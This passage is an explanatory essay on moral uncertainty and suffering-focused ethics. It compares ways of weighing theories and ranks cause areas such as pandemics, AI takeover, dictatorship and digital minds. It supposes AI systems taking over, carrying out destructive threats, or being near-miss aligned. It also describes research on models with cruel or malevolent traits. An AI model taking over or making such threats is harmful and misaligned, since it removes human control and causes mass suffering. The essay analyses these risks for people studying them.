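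The parliament also prevents an unlikely theory from dictating the result. If the asymmetric view had 1% of the delegates, the unbounded view had the rest, and they made no deal, the upside-focused option would have a 99% chance of winning. The asymmetric view's delegates could offer votes on other questions in exchange for a safer plan, but they couldn't force the others to accept one. People who dislike fanaticism see this as the approach's main advantage. But if the asymmetric view is right and the upside-focused option leads to dystopia, the parliament will have allowed enormous suffering because the correct theory had too few delegates.

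In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) studied a related model that replaces voting with the Nash bargaining solution from economics. In its simplest form, this selects the option with the largest product of the parties' gains over what each would get without an agreement. They found it somewhat less prone to fanaticism than expected moral value, but tentatively preferred expected moral value overall. In the 2024 journal version, they considered it an open question whether bargaining was better than expected moral value with a structural scale such as variance normalisation.

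The result of a bargain depends heavily on what happens if the delegates don't agree. If the safety-focused option were the default, the delegates for both bounded views would reject the compromise, since it would give them 0.72 instead of 0.77. If the upside-focused option were the default, the delegates for the asymmetric view would accept almost anything that reduced the risk of dystopia. The theories don't determine the default, so this approach replaces the problem of choosing a scale with the problem of choosing a default.

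A simpler option for donors is to divide their money in proportion to their credences. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, find this intuitively attractive in many cases and note that some philanthropists already do something like it. In an example from the Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, a donor splits her earnings 60/40 between the causes that two theories favour. Someone with 30% credence in an asymmetric view could likewise spend 30% of their donations on preventing very bad futures, regardless of the scale they would use to compare the theories.

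Dividing resources works less well when the two causes conflict. If survival is good on the total view but bad in expectation on the asymmetric view, a donor who spends one share on preventing extinction does something the asymmetric view counts as harm. Both theories would favour a different use of the money, such as making a very bad future less likely if humanity survives. People also cannot divide a decision like the one between the safety-focused and upside-focused options, because everyone would share the same future.

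## What would someone who accepts such a view do differently?

Most people choose which charity to support or which problem to work on, not whether humanity should gamble on the best future. In 2018, Lukas Gloor, Sotala's co-author on the risks of astronomical suffering, examined these everyday choices for what he called "downside-focused" views, under which one should mostly try to make bad things less likely.

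Whether a view is downside-focused depends partly on how well you expect the future to go. Gloor roughly counted a view as downside-focused if it held that preventing extreme suffering matters at least 100, or perhaps 1,000, times as much as creating the best kind of happiness. The example function meets this threshold for very large futures, where the ratio is about 10,000, but not for small ones.

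### Gloor's priorities in 2018

Gloor rated work on pandemics and nuclear war low. Suffering on a cosmic scale would probably require expansion into space, so extinction would remove nearly all the risk of humanity causing it. But he also thought 80–90% of such catastrophes would only delay space settlement, so preventing them would also avoid the worse futures that survivors might build. He tentatively concluded that this benefit was too small to outweigh the added risk from making space settlement more likely.

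On his figures, the question is closer than that suggests. Suppose survival is worth −100 in expectation, and a catastrophe has a 15% chance of ending humanity and an 85% chance of delaying it. Preventing the catastrophe then does good overall if the rebuilt civilisation would be worth less than about −118. Gloor thought it more likely than not that things would be worse after recovery.

Gloor saw AI differently because a misaligned superintelligence might itself spread suffering through space. An AI that cared about suffering would accept slightly less efficient robots or coarser simulations to avoid causing it. The main danger of alignment work was a near miss, in which an AI is almost but not quite aligned. Gloor judged this work roughly neutral or slightly positive if researchers paid little attention to the worst outcomes, and strongly positive if they took great care to avoid them.

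Because of that worry, he advised developers to build systems that people can still correct, and not to try to give early AI systems a complete account of human values. He thought a more limited AI that helped prevent arms races could give everyone more time. He also strongly recommended work on AI policy.

Gloor thought people often overrate the chance for our descendants to correct course. If wise and compassionate people end up in control, they will already have avoided most of the bad futures.

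Gloor has since said that some plausible views don't fit neatly on his scale, and that he has no principled way to assign probabilities to the various bad futures. Others who share his concern for suffering doubted that AI should come first. Vinding's *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2018) criticised another of Gloor's essays paragraph by paragraph. The Center for Reducing Suffering, where Vinding works, is still agnostic about how best to influence AI because, according to its *Strategic Plan*, it is uncertain whether, when and in what form powerful AI will emerge. There is much less doubt now than in 2018 that powerful AI will emerge.

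### Comparing six kinds of work

A rough model shows how priorities differ between the total view and the example function. Suppose there is a 2% chance of extinction from pandemics or other causes besides AI, an 8% chance of an AI takeover that leaves the universe empty, and a 90% chance that people keep control. If they do, the future usually contains a million billion good lives, with three exceptions:

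- There is a 5% chance of a lasting dictatorship with half as many lives. These are good lives, except that one dictator in 10,000 is cruel enough to create a million billion bad ones.
- There is a 0.1% chance that 1% of the million billion lives are those of digital minds that suffer because nobody protects them.
- There is a 3-in-a-million chance that AI systems carry out threats that create a million billion bad lives.

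These probabilities are only illustrations. The table shows how much expected value rises if someone makes each problem 1% less likely, for example by cutting the risk of an AI takeover from 8% to 7.92%.

| Problem | Assumed probability | Gain on the total view | Gain on the example function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from causes besides AI | 2% | 180 | 0.015 |
| AI takeover | 8% | 780 | 0.064 |
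| Lasting dictatorship | 5% | 250 | 0.05 |
| Neglected digital minds | 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Threats between AI systems | 3 in a million | 0.06 | 0.03 |

On the total view, the last two problems hardly matter compared with the first three. On the example function, neglected digital minds come first and pandemics last. Different probabilities would change the order. But compared with its value on the example function, preventing extinction would still be worth thousands of times as much on the total view, and preventing suffering only about twice as much.

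General alignment work does well on both views, but on the example function this depends on Gloor's precautions. On that function, the work would do more harm than good if more than about one in 12,500 of the averted takeovers led to a million billion bad lives through a near miss. On the total view, nearly half of them would have to lead to that outcome. The case for alignment is stronger if takeovers themselves sometimes cause mass suffering. If one in 10,000 did so on this scale, the gain on the example function would rise from 0.064 to 0.14.

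Both views also favour keeping cruel or fanatical people from gaining permanent power. On the total view, nearly all the gain comes from preventing ordinary dictatorships, which would halve the number of good lives in the future. On the example function, half as many good lives are still worth 99.98 out of 100, so the gain comes almost entirely from preventing the rare ruler who would create suffering on purpose. Two donors could therefore support the same project but disagree about which dictators it is most important to prevent.

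They could disagree more sharply about digital minds. A ban on creating such minds might shrink the future from a million billion good lives to 9,900 billion. This would lower the future's value by about 1 on the example function but by 99% on the total view. A rule that any digital minds we create must have good lives would suit both, if we knew how to tell whether their lives were good. Researchers have only begun to work on that. Rethink Priorities' *2025 Results* (2025) describes a workshop at New York University to inform a planned "Digital Consciousness Model". The high score for this work also depends on separate aggregation, and would be close to zero on a joint view.

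Preventing conflict between AI systems scores low in the table only because of the low probability assumed for destructive threats. Someone who thought such threats ten times as likely would rank this work above everything else on the example function, but still far below work on pandemics on the total view. Supporters of the total view would have little reason to oppose it, though, since nobody benefits when AI systems carry out their threats.

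Research on values could affect several of these problems at once. If it made each of the last three problems half a percent less likely, the gain would be 125 on the total view and 0.09 on the example function, more than the gain from alignment in the table. But it is hard to agree on which values to promote. Someone who holds the total view might want people to care more about filling the universe with happy lives, which a supporter of an asymmetric view might consider dangerous. The two have more reason to agree on promoting concern for every being that can suffer. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* warns that aligning AI with society's current values could preserve our moral blind spots, even permanently. If so, alignment could succeed technically and still leave digital minds unprotected.

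### Maxipok and its critics

Nick Bostrom proposed a simpler rule, "Maxipok", for people who want to do good impartially: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that this rule makes sense only if, whatever we do, nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or extremely good. We could then help only by making an extremely good future more likely.

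The paper considers three reasons to expect such a split. Any decent civilisation might eventually converge on the best way to live. Value might have a ceiling low enough for most surviving civilisations to get close to it. Or the best use of resources might be so much better than any other that the rest are nearly worthless by comparison. The paper argues that none of these reasons is convincing. For instance, groups with different values might divide up space, and the future could then achieve any fraction of its potential.

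Some of these outcomes could also be permanent. AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and a group that settled a star system might be able to defend it against much stronger rivals. The paper therefore recommends delaying or improving decisions that would be hard to reverse. Governments could temporarily ban space settlement, for example, or require regular renewal of treaties on the rights of digital beings.

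A supporter of an asymmetric view can agree with Maxipok about good futures, because the differences between them hardly matter close to the ceiling. The paper's main counterexample to Maxipok then no longer works. In it, a world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero but permanently make civilisation 5% less valuable. Maxipok favours the government, which the paper calls a mistake. If the 5% consists of fewer good lives, the total view supports the paper's verdict. On the example function, however, a million billion good lives are worth 99.99 and 5% fewer are worth almost exactly the same, so removing the extinction risk adds about 1 and having fewer lives subtracts almost nothing.

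But the government in this example would also permanently increase authoritarian control. If that raised the probability of a million billion bad lives by more than about one in a million, someone using the example function would reject the government too.

An asymmetric view differs from Maxipok most clearly when the alternatives are all bad. A lasting hell and an empty universe both count as existential catastrophes, so under Maxipok preventing one is as valuable as preventing the other. On the example function, preventing the hell is about 10,000 times as valuable. Halving the hell's size has no value under Maxipok, because the outcome still isn't OK, but it has a value of 500,000 on the example function.

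*Beyond Existential Risk* proposes focusing instead on "grand challenges", events for which decisions about them could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. In the model above, the future is worth about 72 on the example function, so a decision would qualify if it changed the risk of a million billion bad lives by 7 in 100 million. Many decisions about AI might have that effect, but nobody could detect a change so small.

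### What organisations do and spend

Two small organisations work mainly on preventing very bad futures. The larger is the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London charity with the two research programmes mentioned earlier, on harmful traits in AI models and on conflict between AI systems.

For the first, researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk led work on "inoculation prompting". They train a model on examples that show an unwanted trait, but add an instruction that asks for the trait. Training then puts less pressure on the model to adopt the trait in general. When the instruction is removed, the model shows the trait much less than one trained without the instruction. In one test, the training examples were all in Spanish and in capital letters, with an instruction to speak Spanish. Without the instruction, the trained model replied in English but still used capitals. In its *Summer Update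 2026* (2026), the Center announced that it would narrow the programme to malevolent personas.

The second programme studies "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off, whatever strategies they started with. The surrogate goals described earlier, which draw threats away from what people care about, are an attempt at such an improvement. In 2026 the center began testing whether AI models make commitments that would rule out these improvements. It also drafted proposals for AI companies, but says its "very limited capacity" has held back progress.

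In its *2025 Budget*, the Center on Long-Term Risk planned to spend about £1.5 million, including £880,000 on employees but excluding a separate grant fund. Its total spending rose from £1.72 million in 2022 to £2.36 million in 2024, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history*. For 2026, it asked donors for $400,000 in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, partly to hire up to three more researchers for its work on AI traits.

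The Center for Reducing Suffering is much smaller. It publishes books and essays on s-risks and on ethical views that give priority to suffering, and it runs introductory courses. According to its fundraising post, *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2025), its annual budget was usually about $125,000, all of its money came from individual donors, and it expected to need at least $200,000 for 2026. It had seven people, equivalent to about five full-time staff, and one founder took no regular salary.

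Together, the two organisations probably planned to spend a little over $2 million in 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risk of extinction from AI, expected to spend about $7.1 million that year (MIRI 2025). Longview, which advises donors, directed more than $50 million.

These comparisons make the problem look more neglected than it is, because other groups also do work that someone with an asymmetric view would favour. Longview helped start research on digital sentience, and Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) includes plans to work with AI companies on safeguards against power grabs.

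### Does anyone know how to reduce these risks?

The main practical objection to funding such work is that nobody knows whether it will help. *Addressing Challenges for S-Risk Reduction* acknowledges that even people who strongly endorse the goal are often very unsure how to pursue it. The Center for Reducing Suffering mentions the lack of reliable feedback and the danger of accidental harm in its plan.

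The Center on Long-Term Risk studies how its own projects could backfire. Its work on safe Pareto improvements includes cases in which promoting them might undermine them. A known side effect of inoculation prompting is that a prompt resembling the training instruction can still bring out the unwanted trait.

Jesse Clifton, the director of the Center on Long-Term Risk until January 2025, draws a more radical conclusion in *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), written with Sylvester Kollin and two others. They develop the idea that we should set aside the consequences we are clueless about and decide on the basis of the rest. They argue that this favours helping people and animals in the near term over trying to improve the distant future. Someone who accepts an asymmetric view could follow this advice by reducing suffering today, perhaps on factory farms, since each bad life counts in full whenever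 it occurs.

The neglect of a problem is a reason to expect work on it to have a large effect, but not a reason to expect that effect to be good. This weakens the usual reply that easy opportunities probably remain because so few people have looked for good ones. Suppose a project has a 55% chance of making very bad futures 1% less likely and a 45% chance of making them 1% more likely. Its expected benefit is a tenth of what it would be if success were certain. If the chances are even, the expected benefit is zero, however few people work on the problem.

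The reply is more convincing for projects whose direction of effect is fairly clear. At a workshop the Center on Long-Term Risk held in February 2026, outside experts stressed the importance of testing models for unambiguously bad behaviours. If developers find that a model enjoys cruelty or readily makes destructive threats, they don't need to predict the next million years to see that they should remove the trait. It is much less clear that removing it would prevent any suffering on a vast scale, because later systems might acquire the trait another way.

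Research can also be worth funding before anyone knows which projects help, if it can show which ones do. The Center for Reducing Suffering takes this approach, aiming to put future researchers in a better position instead of committing to one plan now. It describes this strategy as inspired by "patient philanthropy", which usually means investing money to spend later. But waiting helps only if the important decisions are still open when researchers have learned enough to inform them. *Beyond Existential Risk* estimates that civilisation is at least as likely to become locked into a lasting course this century as to go extinct, and identifies advanced AI as one of the two main ways such lock-in could happen.
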